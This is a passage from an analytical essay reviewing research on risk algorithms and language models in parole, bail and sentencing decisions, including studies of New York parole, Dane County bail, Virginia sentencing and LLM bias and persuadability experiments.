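They found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to react less strongly to striking events and to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. For instance, a judge might learn in court that a defendant has just lost his home, which could matter more than anything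 in his record.

The 90% and Rambachan's 20% could both be right, even if they came from the same courts. Rambachan counts a judge as mistaken only when no permitted set of values could explain the judge's decisions. The comparison behind the 90% treats preventing misconduct as the only aim once the release rate is fixed, so the judge who released the mother for her children's sake would count as less accurate under it too.

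For a parole board, the 10% are good evidence that some officials learn useful things from a hearing. A court or board that required everyone to follow the score would lose that information, but it can't identify which officials to trust from the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of comparisons between people and algorithms as mixed. Experiments can give both the same task, but they simplify what a real judge sees, while in studies of court records some outcomes were never observed.

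### Released and refused in New York State

Both problems are harder with parole boards because they release fewer people and usually consider more than risk. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, examined New York's state board, which granted parole in just under 20% of hearings between 2012 and 2015. They trained a model on the 4,168 men released in that period, using 91 facts such as age, sentence length and earlier arrests. The model combined several statistical methods, giving most weight to those that best predicted cases outside their training data. It estimated each man's chance of any arrest within three years and of an arrest for a violent felony.

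The men the board refused had much the same range of predicted risks as the men it released. If the board had been deciding mainly by risk, and the model was roughly right, the refused men should have had considerably higher predicted risks.

Laqueur and Copus couldn't check the model's predictions about denied applicants by comparing lenient and strict commissioners, because their data didn't identify who had decided each case. Even with that information, the comparison would have covered only some of those applicants. If the most lenient commissioner released 40% of applicants, for example, the predictions for the other 60% would remain untested.

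Instead, they followed 6,784 men who were refused parole but later left prison when their sentences ran out. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately. It predicted that 9% would be arrested for violent felonies, but 11.7% were. The panels had apparently noticed some danger that the model didn't capture, or had used recorded facts in ways that it didn't, but the difference was modest. The men might have become safer between their last hearing and their release, but the wait was typically about nine months, and those who waited longer were no less likely to be arrested.

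However, the check leaves out murderers who were refused parole and whose maximum sentence is life, because they never reach the end of it. They are also the people a board is most likely to refuse for reasons other than risk.

Another check partly addresses this gap. In 2017 the board's release rate rose to 31%, although the recorded characteristics of applicants had hardly changed, so the board was probably releasing men it would have refused earlier. The model predicted that 15% of the 1,998 men released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the extra men released account for the whole difference, their arrest rate must have been about 50% higher than predicted. The model also predicted that 3% would be arrested for a violent felony, which was correct.

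To allow for larger errors than these, the researchers also calculated what would happen if every refused man were twice as risky as the model predicted. The table shows their results for 2015.

| | Any arrest within three years, same number released | Violent felony arrest, same number released | Highest release rate without raising either arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's decisions | 33% | 6% | 20% (actual rate) |
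| Release by predicted risk, if the model is accurate | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| The same, if refused men are twice as risky as predicted | 17% | 3% | 49% |

Laqueur and Copus claim that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the arrest rate. The number of arrests would still rise, because the arrest rate is a share of the people released. Of 1,000 applicants, the board would release 200, and about 12 of them would be arrested for a violent felony. At a 49% release rate and the same 6% arrest rate, about 29 would be arrested. Some of those 17 extra arrests would have happened later anyway, since many refused applicants are eventually released. The higher release rate would also free 273 more people who would not be arrested for a violent felony, or about 16 for each extra arrest. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a violent arrest is judged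 to be than keeping someone in prison who would not have been arrested for one.

The results for a fixed number of releases are harder to dispute. Even on the pessimistic assumption, the board could have released as many men and halved the share arrested for violence. The researchers also estimate that it could have eliminated racial differences in release rates while keeping almost all of the other gains.

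### How much could desert explain?

New York law allowed the parole board to consider more than risk. In 2011 the legislature amended the law to focus decisions on rehabilitation and risk, but it still barred release that would too greatly diminish the seriousness of the crime. Montana's board uses a similar ground. Laqueur and Copus accept that they can't tell whether the New York board predicted badly or gave priority to something else, such as retribution.

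They suspect that retribution or fear of a backlash played a part. Only about 1% of the men released after a sentence for second-degree murder were arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary. Yet both groups had a slightly better than average chance of parole, by about 4 percentage points for murder and 3 for burglary. The board therefore gave murderers almost no credit for being so much safer, although the 1% comes only from those it chose to release, and those it refused may be riskier. Men convicted of first-degree rape had a chance of parole about 10 percentage points below average, although they too were arrested less often than others after release.

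The Vera Institute of Justice, which campaigns to reduce imprisonment, read 168 transcripts of hearings in which the board refused parole. Laqueur and Copus report that most of the applicants had low risk scores and good prison records, and that Vera concluded the board had refused them because of their original crimes. Transcripts are better evidence of motive than arrest statistics, but an advocacy group chose and interpreted these transcripts.

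If a parole board also considers how much punishment people deserve, this could, in principle, hide a sensible use of risk. In the invented figures below, a board releases the safer people within each type of offence but is stricter with murderers.

| | Released | Average risk | Refused | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 20 | 2% | 80 | 6% |
| Burglary | 50 | 20% | 50 | 30% |
| Everyone | 70 | 15% | 130 | 15% |

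Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that this board ignored risk. This effect probably doesn't explain the New York results, because it requires murderers to be released much less often than burglars, and in New York the two rates were about the same. Prisoners with no maximum sentence, including those serving life, were released more often than average, at a rate of 27%.

The board might still have been judging people within each type of offence by how much punishment they deserved, for instance by refusing parole to men whose killings were especially cruel. The model's 91 facts include the charge but not how the crime was committed. If cruelty has little to do with future risk, such a board would release some men and refuse others who were equally risky, as New York's did.

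The finding that risk played a small part in the board's decisions therefore still holds, but it shows that the board was mistaken only if parole should depend mainly on risk. Laqueur and Copus lean towards that view, and say that their estimates also measure the harm from a law that lets the board consider other things. On their figures, if the board was basing its decisions on what prisoners deserved, the result was three or four extra people arrested for violence per 100 released. A supporter of retribution might think those extra arrests were justified, but would have to defend that view openly.

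What prisoners deserved is also a poor explanation for the rise in the release rate from about 20% in 2015 to more than 40% in 2018, because it can't have changed that much in three years. The rise followed critical press coverage and the governor's appointment of six new commissioners. Either the earlier board was too harsh, the later one was too lenient, or the law is vague enough to allow both approaches. A model trained on the earlier decisions would have learned the values of commissioners the governor would soon replace.

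UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions*, an article from Laqueur's university, explains that Laqueur and Copus want algorithms to diagnose problems in the parole system, not to replace the people who run it. They don't recommend that a board use their model to decide cases. Diagnosis requires less accuracy in individual forecasts. An error in one man's forecast can keep him in prison if the board relies on it, but it makes little difference to an estimate based on thousands of cases.

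This kind of diagnosis can show that a board departs from the forecast, and roughly what is lost when it does, but only the commissioners can explain why. Regulations adopted in New York in 2016 require the board to explain in writing any refusal that departs from an applicant's COMPAS scores. An honest explanation would show whether the panel disagreed with the forecast, or accepted it and refused parole anyway.

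## Can language models do the weighing that formulas leave out?

Laqueur and Copus's model of New York parole decisions left out how each man committed his crime. A language model can read those details in his file, along with letters and hearing transcripts, and give reasons for its recommendation.

A language model also has no table of points. In a points-based score, a disciplinary report counts for the same number of points for every applicant. The billions of numbers that engineers call a language model's weights control how it continues a text, and none of them stands for remorse or the seriousness of a crime. The fact that Thomas dodged restitution could count heavily if his file were full of small frauds, and hardly at all if it showed that he had later paid everything he owed. Parole law leaves panels free to weigh facts in this way. But nobody can look up how much the restitution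 counted. To find out, someone has to change the file and run the model again.

Suttle reports in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish solicitors, that courts and agencies in several jurisdictions are already testing or using language models to support their decisions. The most limited use is to have a model read documents without recommending a decision. In the study of parole hearings in Kentucky and Nevada, GPT-4.1 rated the remorse in each transcript, and the rest of the analysis used an ordinary regression. Other researchers want to build a tool that extracts factors from California's hearing transcripts and flags decisions that look inconsistent. In *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability*, an article for a newspaper written by prisoners, Johnson (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that the state corrections department blocked these researchers' request for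 records. A more ambitious use is to give a model the whole file and ask whether the person should be released.

### One hundred and fifty Israeli parole cases

*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on 150 Israeli parole cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. The models' recommendations agreed with the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases, and leaned consistently towards rehabilitation. The researchers see the results as a basis for using AI to support human judgement in parole, not to replace it.

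An agreement rate means little without a baseline. If a board grants parole to a share b of applicants and a model recommends it for a share m, and the two have nothing to do with each other, then

agreement by chance = b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − m).

The grant rates below are invented. In each row the model's rate is 20 percentage points higher than the board's, because a model that leans towards rehabilitation would probably recommend release more often.

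| Board grants | Model grants | Agreement by chance | Agreement if the model refused everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 40% | 56% | 80% |

Agreement of 68% would be well above chance in the first row, while 56% would be exactly the chance rate in the last row. If the board refused more than 68% of the applicants in the pilot, predicting refusal every time would have matched its decisions more often than any of the models did. With 150 cases, an agreement rate of about 60% also has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way.

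*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) describes a larger test, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued before the US Supreme Court in its 2025 term. Some of the forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but here too, conventional measures made the models look better than they were.

The direction of the disagreements would be more informative than the overall rate. In the first row of the table, agreement is 68%. Out of 100 cases, the model would release 26 people whom the board refused and refuse 6 whom the board released. If the model ranked applicants as the board did but accepted a higher level of risk, they would disagree on only 20 cases, and the model would be more lenient in all of them. The 6 cases where the model was stricter show that it ranked some applicants differently from the board, so a researcher should read those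 files first.

It's also unclear why the models leaned towards rehabilitation. They may have rated the applicants as less dangerous than the board did, or treated a needless refusal as a more serious mistake. The board may also have met applicants whose remorse was less convincing in person than on paper. Israeli boards receive recommendations from a separate rehabilitation authority. *Rehabilitation vs Risk*, an analysis of documents from 306 cases, found that factors concerning rehabilitation were enough to predict the authority's recommendations, whereas the boards seemed to give similar weight to rehabilitation and risk. A model that relied heavily on the authority's reports would lean the same way as the authority.

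The researchers call this lean a bias, which assumes that the parole board weighs the considerations correctly. But *Access to Justice via Parole* found that minority prisoners had lower odds of parole.

### Closer to the average judge

Sentencing allows a finer comparison because a prison sentence is a number. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers tried prompts with no examples, with a few examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Every model's sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

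The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence. They argue that a model that beats the judges on this measure must be closer to "any plausible ground truth", but this doesn't follow. If five judges choose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, their average is 8, and they are 2.4 years away from it on average. A model that chooses 7 is one year away, so it beats the judges. But if the correct sentence is 12 years, the model is wrong by five years and the judges by four on average.

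Averaging many judgements reduces random errors, but a mistake that most judges share will remain in the average. If most of them are too lenient towards rapists, a model that matches the average will be too lenient as well. And where judges disagree about what a crime deserves, their average is a compromise between their values, not a more accurate measurement.

The comparison of consistency also favours the models, because it compares 123 different judges with repeated answers from one model, which are more like one judge deciding the same case many times. Magistrates in Houston seemed to agree with themselves more often than with each other. A system that answered "eight years" to every case would show no disparity, so a test of weighing has to include cases in which the sentence ought to change.

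*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a related pilot, used real cases with different sentences. The models' predictions correlated strongly with the courts' sentences, were about as severe, and were consistent across runs and models. The pilot's data file, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv* (Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph, 2024), dates from October 2024, so the models must be at least that old.

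A strong correlation is easier to get when cases differ widely in seriousness, because a model can do well just by predicting longer sentences for the crimes courts punish most severely. *AI in terrorism sentencing* covered a narrower group, attempted murders related to terrorism. The predictions were again close to the real sentences, but the models had significant trouble with the details of particular cases. Those details matter a great deal in parole, where a panel may see several people in a week who committed the same crime and differ mainly in what they have done since.

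### Consistent about what?

A model can be consistent by weighing the right facts the same way every time or by repeating the same prejudice. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated an earlier mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases, replacing the people with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all older models. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models gave more consistent verdicts than human jurors and needed more evidence to convict, but they showed the same psychological biases.

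Some biases may be stronger in models than in people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for the halo effect, in which a person's prestige improves how others judge them, and the virtuous victim effect, in which people see someone as more moral for having been wronged. Compared with people, the models showed a smaller halo effect but a larger virtuous victim effect. A parole board that used such a model would need to check how it responds to victims' statements, particularly where current danger is the only legal test for release.

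Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman of the Hebrew University compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by AI models with those of around a thousand people. The tasks were everyday ones, such as choosing a babysitter or deciding how much to lend a small business. According to the university's press release, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), the amounts in the financial tasks changed with a person's age or religion even when every other detail was identical. The models often disagreed, and sometimes one rewarded a trait that another penalised.

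The choice of model can determine the answer. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other side can receive full compensation. Given the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Each was highly consistent, so a client who consulted only one would have had no sign that the question was open.

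If a state used one model for every parole hearing, any prejudice in the model would affect every applicant, but that consistency would also make the prejudice easier to detect. A researcher can change the applicant's religion in a thousand copies of a file and count how often the model's answer changes, which is impossible with a commissioner.

### The letter of the law

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested how GPT-4o balances legal rules against sympathy. It repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and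 Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like a human judge, but none worked.

They have since tested newer models on a more ordinary question, which US state's law applies to a road accident. According to SUD.UA's *GPT-5 одержал победу над судьями-людьми в юридическом противостоянии*, a Russian-language summary of an English news report, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% for 61 federal judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79% and GPT-4.1 50%. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, describes AI models as making no mistakes on this task, but only two of the seven models in SUD.UA's list had perfect scores.

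Posner and Saran don't conclude that the models are better judges. They see human judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result as a strength. But whether it is a strength depends on the judge's reason for departing. A judge who bends a rule to spare someone an absurd penalty is using that freedom well, but a judge who is gentler with a war criminal because the defendant seems likeable is harder to defend. The experiment shows that sympathy influenced the judges, but it doesn't show that their decisions were better as a result.

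A model that follows the law strictly might apply California's parole test more faithfully than a commissioner who fears a backlash, because it would consider only current danger. But even strict application of the test requires a judgment about how much danger is "unreasonable".

The strongest evidence on how language models weigh competing considerations comes from Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They ran six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, on cases where following the law conflicts with doing justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the two aims, but the models didn't. Considerations of justice had little effect on the models' decisions when they were told to follow the law, and legal rules had little effect when they were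 told to do justice.

A tenant might miss a legal deadline by one day because she was in hospital. Some judges would enforce the deadline and others would excuse her, and many would want to know how much the delay hurt the landlord. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would enforce the deadline or excuse her depending on which instruction it was given, so the person who wrote the instruction would have decided the case.

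This would be a serious problem in Montana, where the seriousness of the crime can count separately from risk. Thomas could go free if the prompt emphasised risk but stay in prison if it emphasised seriousness. Whoever wrote the prompt would have as much influence as the person who sets a cost ratio, but the choice would be harder to spot in the prompt's wording than in a number.

Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less rigid by asking them to consider how sympathetic the parties were, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding for themselves. Even then, the models remained far more rigid than people. All three models are now old for this field. Newer ones may balance competing considerations better, but the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro aren't evidence of that, because following a rule earned a high score on the road accident question.

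### The same file in a different order

A sound decision shouldn't depend on the order in which the evidence is presented. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The researchers used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with one block of evidence pointing to guilt and one pointing to innocence. They ran each model 720 times with each prompt, varying the order of the blocks, and the models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10.

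GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. People in an earlier experiment with the same cases, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, did the same. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models are improving.

In some runs, the researchers also asked for a provisional rating after the first block of evidence. Asking for it raised GPT-4o's final rating whichever block came first, but raised GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating evidence came second. A parole board that asked a model for an early risk rating before a final recommendation might therefore get a different answer than if it had asked only for the recommendation.

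Better instructions did little to reduce the order effect. Telling the models to act as impartial legal experts made no reliable difference. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully narrowed the gap between ratings in the two orders by 0.32 points, but it had no clear effect on GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify its rating widened the gap by 0.39 points. In every condition the models had to answer with only a number, so the study doesn't show what would happen if they wrote out their reasoning first.

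A board could deal with this more easily in a model than in its own members, who can't hear the same case twice without remembering the first hearing. The board could run each file through the model several times, with the contents in a different order each time, and have the panel look closely at any case where the recommendation changed.

Skilful argument is harder to allow for, because it should sometimes change a good decision-maker's mind. Suttle and Lillis (2026) study how far an AI judge's decision depends on the quality of the advocates in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that neither side was obviously right. Some language models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and others read those arguments and decided the cases.

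In June 2026, The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* reported a study's finding that AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". Suppose an AI judge, given the same law and facts, sides with an applicant 70% of the time when the applicant has the better advocate and 30% of the time when the opponent does. The 40-point difference comes from the advocacy. In parole, such persuadability could favour applicants who have better lawyers or write well. Human boards may have a similar weakness, since applicants in Kentucky and Nevada who spoke more coherently were more likely to get parole.

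### Do the reasons explain the answer?

A language model can produce a page of reasons for every decision, but it generates them as it does any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. The reasons may describe what led to the recommendation, or they may only be a plausible defence of it. In his 2026 lecture, Posner gave this as one of three obstacles to replacing judges with AI. Another, which he called the "paradox of the official story", is that models learn from published opinions, which show how judges justify their decisions in public but not always how they reach them.

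The experiments on order and personal traits give some reason to doubt models' explanations of their decisions. If GPT-5.2 rates a defendant as more likely to be guilty because the incriminating evidence came last, an explanation that cites only the evidence leaves out part of the cause. The same is true if a model lends someone less money because of their religion but explains the decision by citing the business plan.

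Katz and Zamir's results are a little more encouraging. When the models followed the law and ignored justice, their written reasoning ignored justice too, so it at least matched the pattern of their decisions. Faithful reasons would match in this way, but so could reasons a model wrote to suit an answer it had already reached. Having to give reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. A rule requiring reasons may therefore improve a parole panel's decisions without improving a model's.

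Changing the case file is a better way to test what influenced a model's recommendation than reading its explanation. Suppose a model recommends against releasing Thomas and cites his avoidance of restitution. A researcher could delete that episode and run the file again many times. If the model now recommends release, the episode mattered. If it still recommends against release, and now cites the statement from the victim's sister, the original explanation was at best incomplete. The restitution might still have been a real reason, because either fact could have been enough on its own. The researcher would therefore also need to run the file without the sister's statement, and then without either fact.

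## Does a risk score change how officials weigh everything else?

The usual argument for giving officials a risk score is that the tool estimates the risk and the official decides how much it matters against everything else. A commissioner hearing Thomas's case would learn that his chance of a new conviction is 3%. She would still have to decide what to make of the dodged restitution, the twenty years without a fight and the statement from the victim's sister.

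The arrangement fails if she ignores the score, because the board then gains nothing from it. It also fails if seeing the score at the front of the file leads her to think mainly about risk and neglect aims that have no score. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue that such a shift would amount to a public policy change that nobody had debated or approved.

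### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

The field study closest to Thomas's situation is Berk's evaluation of the machine-learning forecasts that Pennsylvania's parole board received. The forecasts distinguished people likely to be rearrested for a violent crime from those likely to be rearrested for a nonviolent one.

Berk measured the forecasts' effect on releases using a close approximation to a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control sort cases almost at random. He measured their effect on rearrests using a form of regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The forecasts had no apparent effect on the overall release rate, but they seemed to change which prisoners the board released. On balance, the evidence suggested that rearrests fell for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

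Supporters of risk scores hope for this result, since the board was as strict as before but apparently chose safer people to release. The board's weights may still have changed, though. If it began releasing low-risk murderers in place of high-risk burglars, it may have corrected a mistake about how dangerous the murderers were, or it may have come to care less about how much punishment they deserved. The release rate and the rearrests would be the same in either case.

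### A randomised trial in Dane County

The strongest field evidence comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first appearance, the judge either grants a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment, the points-based score described earlier, by showing it to the judge in a randomly chosen half of cases.

The assessment rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then uses the three ratings to recommend signature bond or cash bail, taking into account the county's resources and tolerance of misconduct. The recommendation the judge receives therefore reflects both the predicted risk and the county's view of how much risk is too much.

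Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
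| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Agreement when it was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Agreement when it was signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |

Showing the judge the score raised agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, and left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure overstates the score's influence because the judge agreed with the recommendation about as often without seeing it.

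The researchers used the randomisation to test whether the judge's decisions improved, despite the problem of selective labels. In a hypothetical example, the judge sees two groups of 1,000 defendants, one without the score and one with it, and gives 750 people in each group a signature bond. Without the score, 600 of the 750 stay out of trouble, and with it 620 do. Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If 20 more of them received a signature bond when the judge had the score, about 20 fewer must have received needless cash bail. The researchers can work out this difference without knowing the number of needless bail decisions in either group.

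In the real data, neither kind of error changed significantly, but an average can hide changes that cancel out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found little overall effect. It did find some signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

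Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with a hypothetical system that followed every recommendation. That system would have set cash bail more often and made substantially more needless bail decisions. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with failing to set bail for someone who then offends or misses court. For violent crime, the judge alone did better if missing a future offender was less than about three times as bad as a needless bail decision. For missed court dates, the judge did better only if needless bail was at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date. Outside these ranges the comparison was inconclusive, and the score alone was not shown to be better at any ratio between 1:100 and 100:1.

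Many people think missing a violent crime is more than three times as bad as setting bail needlessly, and for them the comparison is inconclusive. Because violent crime is rare, giving the two errors equal weight also puts any system that sets bail often at a disadvantage. If 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime on release, a system that sets cash bail for 36% must be wrong about at least 31% of all defendants, while a judge who sets it for 25% could be wrong about as few as 20%.

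The researchers then asked Llama 3, an older language model, to decide the same cases from the facts used to calculate the score. They instructed it to consider the risk of unnecessary incarceration as well as the risk of misconduct. Llama 3 too was harsher than the judge and made more needless bail decisions.

### Virginia's judges and the young

A score can also have little overall effect because officials use it selectively. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the effects of a points-based score that Virginia introduced in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The legislature wanted to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, so the state's sentencing commission set the cut-off to select the 25% with the lowest scores. A ticked box on the front of the sentencing worksheet recommended an alternative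 punishment for these people. Judges had to look through the other pages to find the score itself, which came without an estimate of the chance of reoffending.

The score influenced sentences. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion based on their score received it.

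Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones, before and after the change. Total use of jail and prison for eligible defendants stayed about the same, but low scorers received shorter sentences and high scorers longer ones. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time, which suggests they didn't find it very helpful.

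This is partly because judges had another aim. Young people reoffend more, so youth added heavily to the score, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less to blame. The table compares the score's estimated effect on defendants under 23, relative to older ones, with the effect in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation.

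| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The judges still gave youth most of the weight they had given it before. Young defendants' chance of jail or prison rose by about a quarter of what full compliance would have produced. As with Pennsylvania's parole board, it's unclear whether the judges had underestimated how often young people reoffend or had come to care less about defendants' age.

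Prosecutors were partly responsible for the score's effects, since most Virginia convictions come from guilty pleas and lawyers had the score while they negotiated. The researchers found no effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

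Sentences for sex offenders fell on average after Virginia introduced a separate risk score for them, even though the score could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have worried less about being blamed when they could point to a low score. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than needlessly locking someone up. If that is right, the score changed how judges weighed the risk to their own careers, which should never have counted. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and judges may instead have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

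In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions was more favourable. A recommendation for alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail or prison for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, according to Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. This fits the earlier finding, because low scorers can benefit while the total use of prison stays the same.

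The press release is less convincing on reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when both the score and the judge favoured an alternative punishment, compared with about 26% when the judge overrode the score and chose incarceration. Yi-Jen Ho, the lead researcher, concludes that following the score reduces reoffending. But judges may have incarcerated the second group because they saw signs of danger that the score missed. If so, some overrides were well informed, as those of the best bail judges in the previous section seemed to be. Judges also rejected recommendations for leniency more often when the offender was Black.

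### A score that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's judges made much less use of their risk score than the state's parole board seems to have made of its forecasts. In 2020 the state told criminal courts to consult a new sentencing tool, which adds up points for age, earlier convictions and a few other facts. Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and officials for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a non-thing". The state's early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

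Distrust of algorithms doesn't seem to explain this, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this version. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial parts. The final version shows a judge only "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, without indicating which, and "NA" if it is typical. The "Additional Information" label is meant to prompt the judge to order a background report, but counties had different practices for ordering these reports, and probation departments received no extra staff to write them. Judges were also poorly informed about the tool.

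Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. She thinks they probably knew more about such tools than most of their colleagues, which makes their neglect of the tool more striking. The tool is unlikely to have displaced other considerations, because it gave judges almost nothing to weigh.

The average effects look larger across many places. In 2019, Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of risk assessment and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. For example, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%, and an odds ratio of 0.85 would reduce a reoffending rate of 30% to 27%.

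Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence for these gains as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a score often makes other changes at the same time. If it also hires more probation officers or tells judges to jail fewer people, a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the score. The Dane County trial avoids this problem and found no significant improvement, although it tested one score in one county.

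### Separating the estimate from the weight

None of these studies measured how risky officials thought each person was, so they couldn't show whether a score changed officials' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to it. Green and Chen designed an online experiment to distinguish the two, with 2,140 members of the US public. About half decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. These loans are meant to help people on low incomes who can't borrow affordably from a bank. In both tasks, participants had to weigh risk against another aim, either liberty or help for poorer households.

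The participants read short profiles based on real defendants and borrowers. Some also saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, rounded to the nearest 10%, with no recommendation. About three-quarters made decisions, while the rest only estimated the risk. Green and Chen kept these groups separate because asking people to estimate risk might make them pay more attention to it. For each profile, they used the average estimate from the group that estimated risk as a measure of how risky the group making decisions thought the person was. They did this separately for participants who had and hadn't seen the algorithm's estimate.

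They could then compare decisions at the same level of perceived risk. When people saw a loan applicant as a 30% risk, the chance of rejection was 8.7% if they had not seen the algorithm's figure and 18.8% if they had. The two chances should have been the same if the algorithm changed only people's estimates of risk. The table shows the changes at two levels of perceived risk.

| Perceived risk | Change in chance of detention | Change in chance of loan rejection |
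|---|---|---|
| 30% | −6.3 points | +10.1 points |
| 50% | +4.7 points | +21.9 points |

In the loan task, seeing the algorithm's figure lowered participants' average risk estimate from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. Yet they rejected about as many applicants (23.1%, compared with 22.1% before). Green and Chen's simulations suggest that rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if the estimates alone had changed. Participants seemed to see the applicants as much safer but also to become less willing to accept risk.

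The published coefficients also give the decision threshold, which is the perceived risk at which participants were as likely to reject an applicant as to approve one. It was about 69% without the algorithm and about 52% with it. Under the threshold rule, this means participants went from treating a bad loan as a little under half as bad as a needless rejection to treating the two as almost equally bad, although nobody had asked them to change how they weighed these errors.

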